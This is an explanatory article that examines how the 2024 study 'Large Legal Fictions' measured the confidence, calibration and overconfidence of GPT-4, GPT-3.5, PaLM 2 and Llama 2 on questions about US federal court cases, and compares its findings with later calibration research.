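# Calibration and Overconfidence of Language Models in "Large Legal Fictions"

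## The study and how it measured confidence

A large language model answers a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some of its answers are false, and these usually read as smoothly as the true ones. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. Users who saw a well-calibrated confidence figure beside each answer would know which answers to check first.

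Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, looked for calibration in models' answers to questions about US federal court cases. They released a first version covering three models in January 2024, and the *Journal of Legal Analysis* published the final version, which added GPT-4, that June. All the models date from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but researchers still use similar measures of confidence.

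### Cases, questions and error rates

"Large Legal Fictions" drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the federal judiciary: the Supreme Court, the regional Courts of Appeals below it, and the District Courts, where most litigation begins. The study spread the sample across years, and for the lower courts also across circuits and states, to avoid drawing mainly recent cases from busy places. It developed fourteen kinds of question.

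| Complexity | What the question asked for | How the authors checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Whether the case exists; its court; its citation; the author of the opinion | Against recorded data |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed; a quotation; a precedent the opinion cites; the year a later decision overruled the case | Against recorded data |
| High | Whether two cases agree | Against recorded data |
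| High | Factual background; procedural posture; subsequent history; core legal question; central holding | By looking for contradictions between two answers |

Not every question suited every case. Only 279 Supreme Court cases were suitable for the overruling question, and the study asked the five open-ended questions in the last row about 100 cases per court level.

"Large Legal Fictions" tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The prompts gave a case's name and usually its citation but none of its text, so the models had to rely on what they had retained from training. Where the format allowed, the study asked each question twice, once without examples and once preceded by three worked examples. It ran more than 800,000 queries in total.

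"Hallucination" can mean an answer that conflicts with the prompt, with the model's training text, or with the facts of the world. Dahl and colleagues tested only for the last kind, specifically answers inconsistent with the facts of the law. When they pooled the nine kinds of question with recorded answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

The pooled figures combine results that vary widely. All four models almost always named the right court for Supreme Court cases, but the citation in the prompt revealed the answer, because *U.S. Reports* contains only Supreme Court cases. For District Court cases, with 94 courts to choose from, they named the wrong one more than 80% of the time. On whether a court affirmed or reversed, most of the error rates were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing randomly between two answers.

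A low hallucination rate in this study does not always mean high accuracy, because the journal version counts an abstention (a refusal to answer or an admission of not knowing) as a non-hallucination. The January version left abstentions out altogether. "Large Legal Fictions" describes abstentions as generally rare, and on most questions they were, but the abstention table in the March 2024 manuscript by Dahl and colleagues shows large exceptions, mainly on requests for quotations and citations. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 declined practically every request for a quotation from a Court of Appeals or District Court case, and its hallucination rate on those requests was zero. When asked for the citations of District Court cases, with examples in the prompt, GPT-4 hallucinated only 27.0% of the time, apparently its best result on that question. But it declined to answer 72.9% of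 the time, so only about one response in a thousand was correct.

### Temperature and the greedy response

When asked a question, a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely continuation, which produces its greedy response. In theory this response never varies, but technical details of how a company runs its model can cause some variation. At higher temperatures, less likely answers appear more often.

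Temperature 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model gives Joseph Story a 70% chance of having written an opinion and John McLean 30%. It will answer "Story" every time at temperature 0 and about seven times out of ten at temperature 1. Models actually generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but "Large Legal Fictions" treats each answer as a single unit. For the questions with recorded answers, the hallucination rates come from greedy (temperature 0) responses, so random variation at high temperatures does not explain them.

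### Sampling agreement

The confidence measure puts the two temperatures side by side. The authors took a model's greedy response to a question, put the same question to the model ten more times at temperature 1, and counted how many of the ten answers matched the greedy one. The share that matched, called sampling agreement from here on, is the model's confidence in that answer. Appendix D of the January version by Dahl and colleagues has the formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

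confidence = (1/K) × Σₖ 1{ f₀(q) = f₁(q)⁽ᵏ⁾ }

Here q is the question, f₀(q) is the greedy response, and f₁(q)⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th answer at temperature 1. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. K, the number of extra answers, was 10.

In an invented example, a model is asked who wrote the majority opinion in *Harlow v. Pike*. Its greedy response is Joseph Story. Of ten further answers, seven name Story, two name McLean and one names Roger Taney, so sampling agreement is 7/10, or 0.7. If the court's records show that McLean wrote the opinion, the greedy response is a hallucination with a confidence of 0.7. The two correct answers lowered the score because they disagreed with the greedy response. "Large Legal Fictions" considers correctness only after scoring confidence, when it compares confidence with accuracy over many questions.

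With ten draws, the confidence score can take only eleven values, and it also varies by chance. If a model's true chance of repeating its answer is 70%, ten draws will give from five to nine matches about 92% of the time. Averaging over thousands of questions removes much of this noise, but a lawyer using the score for a single question would not have that benefit.

"Large Legal Fictions" used sampling to measure confidence because most of the models' probabilities were unavailable. Appendix D explains that OpenAI and Google did not expose them to users of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the March 2024 manuscript adds GPT-4 to the list. Llama 2's probabilities were available because Meta had released the model for download, but the study used sampling there too, which at least puts all four models on the same scale.

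### What "confident" means here

Sampling agreement, the consistency of a model's repeated answers, is one of three common ways to measure its confidence. The other two, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), are using the model's probabilities and asking the model to state its confidence in words.

Token probability is the probability a model computes internally for each piece of text it might produce. Sampling agreement estimates something similar for the whole answer, using only the model's outputs. The two measures can differ when the same answer can be worded in different ways. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Story" and "Joseph Story", neither string has a high probability, but the sampled answers agree perfectly if both are counted as the same judge.

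"Large Legal Fictions" did not ask models how sure they were, so it did not measure stated confidence. The prompts in Appendix B also left little room for a model to volunteer doubt. The question about authorship ends "Provide the first and the last name of the judge ONLY", and the one about existence allows only "yes" or "no". The study instead counts a model as confident when it repeats the same answer. In Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a plain-language summary of the study, the authors write that the models "often overstate their certainty", although no model had stated how certain it was.

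Nobody can tell from this data whether the models would have given similar figures if asked, and later work on other models gives little reason to assume they would. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They scored how decisive the wording of each step was, then had the model continue from the same point ten times and counted the continuations consistent with the original step. A score of 1 would mean wording and consistency matched perfectly. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning problems, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.68 and QwQ-32B scored 0.71.

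Perhaps surprisingly, QwQ-32B sounded less sure on the legal problems than its consistency implied. Its wording averaged 0.62 for decisiveness, while its consistency averaged 0.81. These scores are for reasoning steps, not final answers, so they are only loosely comparable with the 2024 study. Gani and colleagues also found that measures based on token probabilities, the model's internal states and repeated sampling disagreed substantially about the same pieces of reasoning.

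When researchers ask models to give their confidence as a number, the mismatch tends to be in the opposite direction, with stated confidence too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same multiple-choice questions.

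Studies disagree about whether repetition or stated confidence is the better guide to which answers are right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (roughly, it sorted answers into groups whose accuracy differed more), but took about ten times as much computation. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got the opposite result on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence scored a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with less than 80% for agreement with extra samples. However, they drew only three extra samples, where Dahl and colleagues drew ten, and their two models made just seventeen errors between them, so the first paper's larger comparison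 seems more reliable. Either way, the two signals differ enough that a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### Two hard cases for the measure

A model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it, so measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples gives the falsehood a high score. In an extreme example from "Large Legal Fictions", Llama 2, given three worked examples in the prompt, denied the existence of every real Supreme Court case it was asked about. Its calibration error on that task was 0.998, which at zero accuracy means that nearly every repeated answer matched. Newer models still have this problem. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the extra samples unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Researchers have proposed asking a different model as one remedy, since two models often make different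 errors.

This limits the measure, but it is also part of what the authors wanted to find. If a model repeats its errors as consistently as its correct answers, repetition is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and a calibration test should show that.

Conversely, a model can give the same right answer in different words. "Second Circuit" and "United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit" are the same court, but a strict text comparison would count them as a mismatch and score the model as unsure. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same measure, with ten answers at temperature 1, but counts matches with the most frequent answer rather than the greedy one. It warns that exact matching would underestimate consistency on short trivia answers for this reason. Having people or another model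 judge whether two answers mean the same thing helps, though human judges agreed with each other only 87% of the time in one experiment the paper cites.

Appendix D writes the match as a plain equality and gives no rule for variant wordings, so some distortion of the legal results is possible, most likely for the names of courts and judges. Distortion was less likely for several other questions, which called for a year, a citation in a fixed format or a single word. It would have been greatest for requests for a quotation or a cited precedent, where a model that knew an opinion thoroughly could give ten different right answers and score zero. The study's task-by-task calibration results leave out both of these tasks.

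### Questions without a recorded answer

Dahl and colleagues had no database of right answers for the five open-ended questions, such as what a case's central holding was. A common solution is to sample the model repeatedly and treat inconsistency as a sign of error and consistency as a sign of truth. This assumes that the model is calibrated, which was one of the things they wanted to test. They were "unwilling to make this assumption in our legal setting", so they counted contradictions instead.

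The procedure samples two answers to a question at temperature 1 and has GPT-4 judge whether they contradict each other. If they do, at least one must be wrong, and the question counts as a hallucination. In one example, about the insurance case *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company*, the first answer gave the holding as a limit on what an insurer owes for a lost vessel, and the second gave it as a rule on when a foreign insurer may sue in federal court. To check GPT-4's judgment, two of the paper's authors labelled 100 pairs of answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.87 between GPT-4 and one author, 0.77 between GPT-4 and the other, and 0.79 between the two authors.

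Two answers can agree and both be false, so the method gives only a minimum rate of false answers. These minimums are high in both the article's text and its table. In the text, they are 49% or more for factual background and procedural posture, 59% for the core legal question and 63% for the central holding. The table entries, all for GPT-4 on Supreme Court cases, are slightly lower, at 46%, 57% and 60%.

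The minimum is least informative for questions about a case's subsequent history. GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 8% of Supreme Court cases in this task because it tended to reply that the litigation had ended with the Court's decision. Many such cases go back to a lower court and continue, but the method detects only contradictions, so it misses a wrong answer that the model gives twice.

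## Calibration: how closely confidence matched accuracy

To compare confidence with accuracy over thousands of questions, Dahl and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Appendix D defines it as:

ECE = E[ |X − E[Y|X]| ]

X is the confidence of an answer, measured by agreement among sampled answers. Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so E[Y|X] is the share of right answers among those with the same confidence. The absolute value removes the sign of the gap between X and that share, and the outer E averages the gaps over all answers.

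To estimate expected calibration error (ECE), the study sorted the answers by confidence into ten bins with equal numbers of answers, then compared each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

| Bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) is 0.20, counting gaps in both directions. The difference between overall confidence (0.58) and overall accuracy (0.45) is only 0.13, because the model's underconfidence in the low bin cancels some of its overconfidence elsewhere.

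Some of the 0.20 would be noise. In a bin of 100 answers, chance alone shifts the share of correct answers by up to about 0.04 on average, and because ECE ignores the direction of these shifts, they do not cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error, so the study subtracted an estimate of this bias. The choice of bins also affects the result. With only eleven possible confidence scores, many answers tie, and Appendix D does not explain how the study divided ties among bins.

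### GPT-4: fewer errors, worse calibration

The models rank differently by pooled ECE than by error rate. The last column below is the unweighted average of each model's 32 scores in the task-by-task table of the March 2024 manuscript.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Pooled ECE | Average of task-level ECEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 72% | 0.057 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.099 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.190 | 0.21 |
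| Llama 2 | 88% | 0.421 | 0.35 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Dahl and colleagues infer that GPT-4's hallucinations are more likely to mislead users than those of the other two models.

The difference in calibration between the two OpenAI models is clearest on the question of who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, because they were almost equally bad at it. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 named the wrong justice 79.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 79.6%, but their expected calibration errors were 0.443 and 0.208. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy were all overconfidence, as the article reports, GPT-4 repeated its greedy response about 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 41%, though each was right only about 20% of the time.

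The study does not give the average confidence of wrong answers, but these figures put limits on it. Even if GPT-4 had repeated its right answers every time, its wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.55. GPT-3.5's wrong answers can't have averaged above about 0.52. The inference about misleading errors therefore holds for this question, although a user who asks only once would not see the difference. Someone who asked again as a check would get the same wrong name more often from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5.

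GPT-4's disadvantage against GPT-3.5 is less clear in the task-level scores than in the pooled scores. GPT-4 had the higher ECE in 20 of the 32 task-level comparisons. It did worse on most of the questions about existence, citations and authors, but better in every comparison on whether a court affirmed or reversed and on whether two cases agree. Pooling can hide calibration errors because if a model's answers at a given confidence are right too often on one kind of question and too seldom on another, the two gaps cancel. This may be why GPT-3.5's pooled score is so much lower than its average across tasks. However, the pooled and average scores don't cover exactly the same answers, since the pooled scores apparently include requests for quotations and cited precedents, which the task-level table omits.

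The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot may be one cause of poor calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) says that raw models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that training them to follow instructions and please human raters damages calibration even when accuracy improves. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both went through such training, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them.

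### A low ECE does not make a model useful

When asked for the citations of Court of Appeals cases, without examples in the prompt, PaLM 2 got practically every one wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was still close to perfect, at 0.004. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so when every answer is wrong, it equals average confidence. PaLM 2's average confidence was very low because its repeated answers matched its greedy response only about four times in a thousand.

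Llama 2's blanket denials that real Supreme Court cases existed were as wrong as PaLM 2's citations, and neither model gave a useful answer. Anyone who sampled PaLM 2 repeatedly would have seen its citations disagree, a sign that they were unreliable. Llama 2's denials were so consistent that repeated sampling would have given no such warning, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.998.

ECE measures calibration but not discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can't be calculated for either of these tasks because there were no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

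Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. Model A has a confidence of 0.7 in every answer. Its ECE is 0, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Model B has a confidence of 1.0 in its right answers and 0.9 in its wrong ones. Its ECE is 0.27, but a user who discarded every answer with confidence below 0.95 would remove all the errors and keep all the right answers.

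One of the reasons Dahl and colleagues give for studying calibration is that developers could in principle solve the problem of hallucinations by suppressing unconfident answers, if low confidence reliably identified them. Suppression depends on discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the study reports no score for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful than calibration in deployment because it ignores whether the confidence figures match actual accuracy. For a lawyer with time to check only some of the answers, though, their ranking by confidence may matter more than the figures themselves.

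A low ECE can also come from the choice of test questions. GPT-3.5 had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.004 on whether District Court cases exist when the prompt had no examples, but all of these cases were real, so a model that always answered "yes" would get them all right. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 accepted 96.8% of invented District Court cases as real. If it repeated "yes" as consistently for the invented cases as for the real ones, its ECE on them would have been close to 1.

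### Misprints in the published table

Two entries in the journal's table of task-level ECEs differ from the March 2024 manuscript. Both concern whether a case exists.

| Entry | Journal | Manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, District Courts, with examples | 0.096 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4, Supreme Court, without examples | 0.026 | 0.126 |

The journal's ECE of 0.096 for Llama 2 is almost certainly a misprint. Llama 2 got all of these questions wrong, so its ECE equals its average confidence. A score of 0.096 would mean that Llama 2 answered "no" at temperature 0 but gave a different answer more than 90% of the time at temperature 1. That makes little sense for a yes-or-no question, where the greedy response should be the more likely one.

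The GPT-4 entry is harder to settle because either number is possible. The manuscript is the safer choice, since the journal version has at least one other error of this kind. The journal version lists GPT-3.5's hallucination rate for the existence of Supreme Court cases as 0.040, while the manuscript has 0.004. The standard error printed beside it, 0.001, fits only the lower figure. The journal version still had both suspect ECEs when downloaded from the publisher on 24 February 2026.

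The table's heading gives a sample of 100 cases for each court level, but most of the standard errors are about 0.005, far too small for 100 cases. The question about overruled cases, which had 279 cases, has standard errors of roughly 0.02. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so errors of 0.005 imply a sample of around 5,000. In the instructions for the study's code, Dahl and colleagues write that each task normally ran 5,000 queries. The "100" probably came from the table for the open-ended questions, which did use 100 cases per level. If so, the task-level ECEs are more precise than the heading suggests. Rerunning the code's table-generating script on the original results should settle both the sample size and the disputed entries.

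### Harder questions and lower courts

Dahl and colleagues write that calibration was worse on more complex questions and in lower courts. Their table gives some support to the claim about complexity. On its most complex question, whether two Supreme Court cases agree, the ECEs without examples were 0.369 for GPT-4, 0.527 for GPT-3.5, 0.165 for PaLM 2 and 0.564 for Llama 2. On the simpler request for a Supreme Court citation, no model's ECE was above 0.113.

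Complexity may not be the cause, however, since the models got most of the citations wrong and so didn't find that question easy. The number of possible answers also matters. A model that doesn't know a citation can invent any of thousands, and it will seldom invent the same one twice, which keeps its confidence low. With only two possible answers, a model can end up always giving the same one, as Llama 2 seems to have done on the agreement question. Of the 5,000 pairs of cases, 2,839 agree, so a model that always replied "disagree" would be wrong 56.8% of the time with full confidence. Its ECE would be 0.568, nearly the same as Llama 2's.

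The authorship question also breaks the pattern. The study classes it as low in complexity, but GPT-4's ECEs were higher there than on the agreement question. "Large Legal Fictions" attributes this to models overusing the best-known answers when the list of possible answers is long but limited. For Supreme Court opinions, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean.

The claim about lower courts has weaker support. Of the four kinds of question that covered all three court levels, only identifying the court that decided a case shows consistently higher ECEs for the District Courts than for the Supreme Court. That comparison is unfair because the prompt revealed the answer for Supreme Court cases. On the same question, every model made more mistakes for the District Courts than for the Courts of Appeals but had a lower ECE.

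On the other three questions (existence, citation and author), ECE in the manuscript's figures was higher for the District Courts than for the Supreme Court in only four of 24 comparisons, counting each model with and without examples.

GPT-4's scores on authorship, without examples, run directly against the claim:

| Court level | Hallucination rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 79.9% | 0.443 |
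| Courts of Appeals | 95.4% | 0.349 |
| District Courts | 92.2% | 0.302 |

GPT-4 was less accurate about lower-court judges, but it also repeated the same answers less often. Its average confidence at the two lower levels must have been about 0.40 or lower, compared with roughly 0.64 at the Supreme Court. The study found higher hallucination rates for lower courts, but in most of the table their calibration was no worse.

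### Was confidence related to accuracy at all?

Some later accounts describe the calibration results as worse than they were. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a February 2026 article on the legal research site LLRX, says the study found "no correlation between a model's expressed confidence and its actual accuracy". The study did not measure expressed confidence, and it did not find that confidence and accuracy were uncorrelated.

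Dahl and colleagues plot a calibration curve for each model, showing the share of non-hallucinated answers against confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points would lie on the diagonal, where that share equals the confidence. If confidence and accuracy were unrelated, the curve would be flat, and PaLM 2, for example, would be right about 28% of the time whether its confidence was 0.1 or 1.

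PaLM 2's confidence was informative about its accuracy. When it named the court for Supreme Court cases, it was always right and had full confidence. When it gave citations for Court of Appeals cases, it was almost always wrong and its confidence was near zero. Its pooled ECE of 0.057 also rules out a flat calibration curve, where accuracy is the same at every confidence level. With a flat curve, an error that small would require nearly all of its confidence scores to be close to 0.28, and they were not.

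Llama 2 comes closest to LLRX's description. When the prompt included examples, its answers were almost equally consistent whether it was naming the Supreme Court as the deciding court, which was nearly always right, or wrongly denying that real cases existed.

The correlation in the pooled results may be less helpful to users than it looks. Much of it probably comes from differences between kinds of question, as in the PaLM 2 example, and a lawyer already knows that naming the court in a Supreme Court case is easier than recalling a citation. The lawyer needs to know which of twenty citations are wrong, and can't learn that from the pooled curves or the task-level ECEs.

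LLRX sensibly advises readers never to trust an answer because it sounds confident, but that advice needs evidence about how answers sound. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a similar mistake when they cite the study as evidence of invented citations "delivered with complete confidence". By the study's measure, invented citations were among the least confident answers. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 got nearly all of their citations wrong, and neither model's average confidence exceeded about 0.23 on any version of the question.

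### Reporting calibration beside accuracy

Few developers publish figures like these for newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration score, though the researchers say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 discussed calibration, but later releases did not continue the practice.

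"Large Legal Fictions" argues that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one is less confident when it is wrong. Calculating a calibration score takes only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. The paper calls for every benchmark result to include such a score and for reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method.

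The legal results support this proposal, since accuracy alone would have hidden the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on authorship. They also suggest that ECE is not enough as the extra column, because a developer could bring it close to zero by attaching the model's overall accuracy to every answer, as Model A does above. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to game. Although both would have an ECE of 0, Model A would have a Brier score of 0.21, while a model with full confidence in its right answers and none in its wrong ones would score 0.

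None of these measures works well yet for open-ended answers, where researchers first have to decide which answers count as the same and which are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest grouping answers by meaning as a starting point, but they consider the problem unsolved. "Large Legal Fictions" has no ECE for its five open-ended questions, which are the closest in the study to what lawyers research.

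## Overconfidence: which way the errors ran and whether rescaling removes them

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. A model that is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has the same ECE as one that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.6. Users would trust the first model too much because it is overconfident, and would waste time checking good answers from the second, which is underconfident.

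Dahl and colleagues write, "In all cases, the calibration error is in the positive direction", meaning that confidence was higher than accuracy. Their calibration curves show the direction for each model's pooled answers, but their task-by-task table contains only ECEs, which don't show direction. The quoted sentence comes right after a discussion of individual tasks, so readers could easily take it to cover every task.

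### An exception in the tables

Read that way, the claim is wrong for at least one kind of question. When asked without examples whether District Court cases exist, PaLM 2 answered wrongly 1.6% of the time, and its ECE was 0.183. "Large Legal Fictions" does not combine these two figures, but together they show that the error was mostly underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in any group of answers it can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.016 of the ECE, so the remaining 0.167 or more must be underconfidence.

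PaLM 2's average confidence on this question works out at between 0.80 and 0.83, and its accuracy was 0.984. It nearly always answered "yes" at temperature 0, but roughly one in five or six of its samples at temperature 1 differed from its temperature 0 answer. By the same calculation, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were somewhat underconfident in all twelve of their existence scores, although the minimum gap is above 0.04 in only five of them.

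A similar calculation supports the claim elsewhere. Confidence can't fall below 0, so underconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of answers that were right. Without examples, GPT-4 correctly identified who wrote only about 20% of Supreme Court opinions, so overconfidence made up at least 0.24 of its ECE of 0.443. When Llama 2 was given examples and asked who wrote Court of Appeals opinions, overconfidence made up nearly all of its ECE of 0.656.

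Neither calculation is reliable for questions that ask whether a court affirmed or reversed, or whether two cases agree. Several error rates on these questions are exactly 0.500 with a standard error of zero. A model that always gave the same answer would produce that result if the study averaged the error rates for the two possible answers, and such an average can't be compared directly with an ECE.

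The claim may still be true of each model's pooled answers. The safer wording in Stanford HAI's summary is that all the models tended to be overconfident.

PaLM 2's underconfidence is also less reassuring because the test used only real cases. In a separate test, PaLM 2 accepted 70.6% of invented District Court cases as real. On an even mix of real and invented cases, it would have been right about 64% of the time. The study does not report its confidence on the invented cases, but if that had stayed near 0.8, PaLM 2 would have been overconfident by about 16 percentage points on this mix.

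### Overused names

Dahl and colleagues link the high ECEs on the court and author tasks to the models' habit of over-reporting the most prominent courts and authors. An invented example shows how this produces overconfidence. Suppose a model can tell only which decade an opinion comes from, and the busiest justice of that decade wrote 20% of the opinions. If the model sampled names in their true proportions, its greedy response would be that justice, with a confidence of 0.2, and it would be right 20% of the time. If it named the same justice in 60% of its samples, its confidence would be 0.6, but it would still be right only 20% of the time.

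The evidence is a chart comparing the number of Supreme Court opinions each justice wrote in the sample with the number each model attributed to that justice. The models credited a few justices with far too many opinions and the rest with slightly too few. The study has no such chart for courts, so the explanation is less certain for them.

Fame does not explain all of the names that the models overused. Joseph Story, whom Llama 2 overused, wrote the well-known *Amistad* opinion. But John McLean, whom PaLM 2 overused, is better known for dissents, including the one in *Dred Scott*, than for majority opinions, and "Large Legal Fictions" acknowledges that some of these preferences are hard to explain. Whether the name is famous makes no difference to calibration, because any default answer that a model repeats when it lacks the right one will raise its confidence without raising its accuracy.

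### Rescaling the scores

If a model's confidence is reliably too high, one remedy is to lower it afterwards. The authors tried Platt scaling, which in its usual form replaces a raw score s with:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The numbers a and b are fitted on questions with known answers so that the new scores match, as closely as possible, how often the answers were right. The same formula is then applied to new questions. Rescaling does not change the model's answers or, as long as a is positive, their ranking by confidence, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

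Dahl and colleagues reported results for three models in January 2024, and the March manuscript updated them and added GPT-4.

| Model | January: ECE before | January: ECE after | March: ECE before | March: ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not tested | not tested | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 | 0.453 | 0.060 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

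In the March figures, the two models with the worst calibration before rescaling had the best afterwards. Llama 2's improvement is of little practical use, however, because rescaling put all of its confidence scores between 0 and 0.3. Such low scores are reasonable on average for a model with a hallucination rate of 88%, but a user who accepted only answers with a confidence above 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

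Rescaling could do little to improve Llama 2's results. The formula uses only the raw score, so it gives nearly the same new score to Llama 2's correct answers about the Supreme Court and to its equally consistent denials that real cases existed.

GPT-4's improvement may be more useful, since "Large Legal Fictions" mentions no such squeezing for it. But GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 remained relatively poorly calibrated at confidence levels between 0.2 and 0.4. Using a single formula for every kind of question also can't correct errors that run in opposite directions. PaLM 2 needed higher scores on whether real cases exist and lower ones on who wrote an opinion, but one formula adjusts equal raw scores in the same way.

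The need for known answers is a bigger obstacle in practice. The study had none for its open-ended questions. A law firm that wanted rescaled scores for its own research questions would have to collect similar questions, establish the right answers, and probably refit the rescaling whenever the model changed.

### Hard tests and easy tests

PaLM 2's mixture of errors resembles the hard-easy effect, a pattern long known to psychologists in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. They asked the models to state their confidence as a number on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but whether confidence exceeded accuracy or fell short of it depended on the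 test and the model.

| Test | Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | o3 | 82% | 97% |
| Reading questions from the SAT | GPT-4o | 79% | 93% |
| Reading questions from the SAT | o3 | 76% | 98% |

The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The two models' stated confidence was nearly the same, so GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3 was underconfident by 15.

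Because tests differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which little besides difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates their age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US government life tables. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but by too little. It averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the real probability was 92.0%.

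The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the six others. Memory may explain some of that difference, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of recalling the life tables in over 70% of their answers. But two Claude models showed almost no such signs, and the effect was still weaker in them than in most non-reasoning models.

PaLM 2 fits the pattern on two of the legal questions. It was underconfident about whether real cases exist, which was an easy question for it, and overconfident about who wrote Court of Appeals opinions, which it got right about 1% of the time. This is partly unavoidable, because confidence can't go far above an accuracy near 100% or far below one near 0%. Citations were just as hard for PaLM 2, but its confidence in them was near zero. When confidence is measured by how often a model repeats an answer, hard questions lead to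 overconfidence only if the model has a default answer.

### More recent models

Tests of models from 2026 have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) had fifteen models answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was severely overconfident on two of them. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

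Sánchez (2026) found a similar split on an easy chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 97.1%, but Fable 5's stated confidence averaged 89.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 97.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 97.8%, but scored only 84.3%. The quiz had just 34 underlying questions, so small differences mean little.

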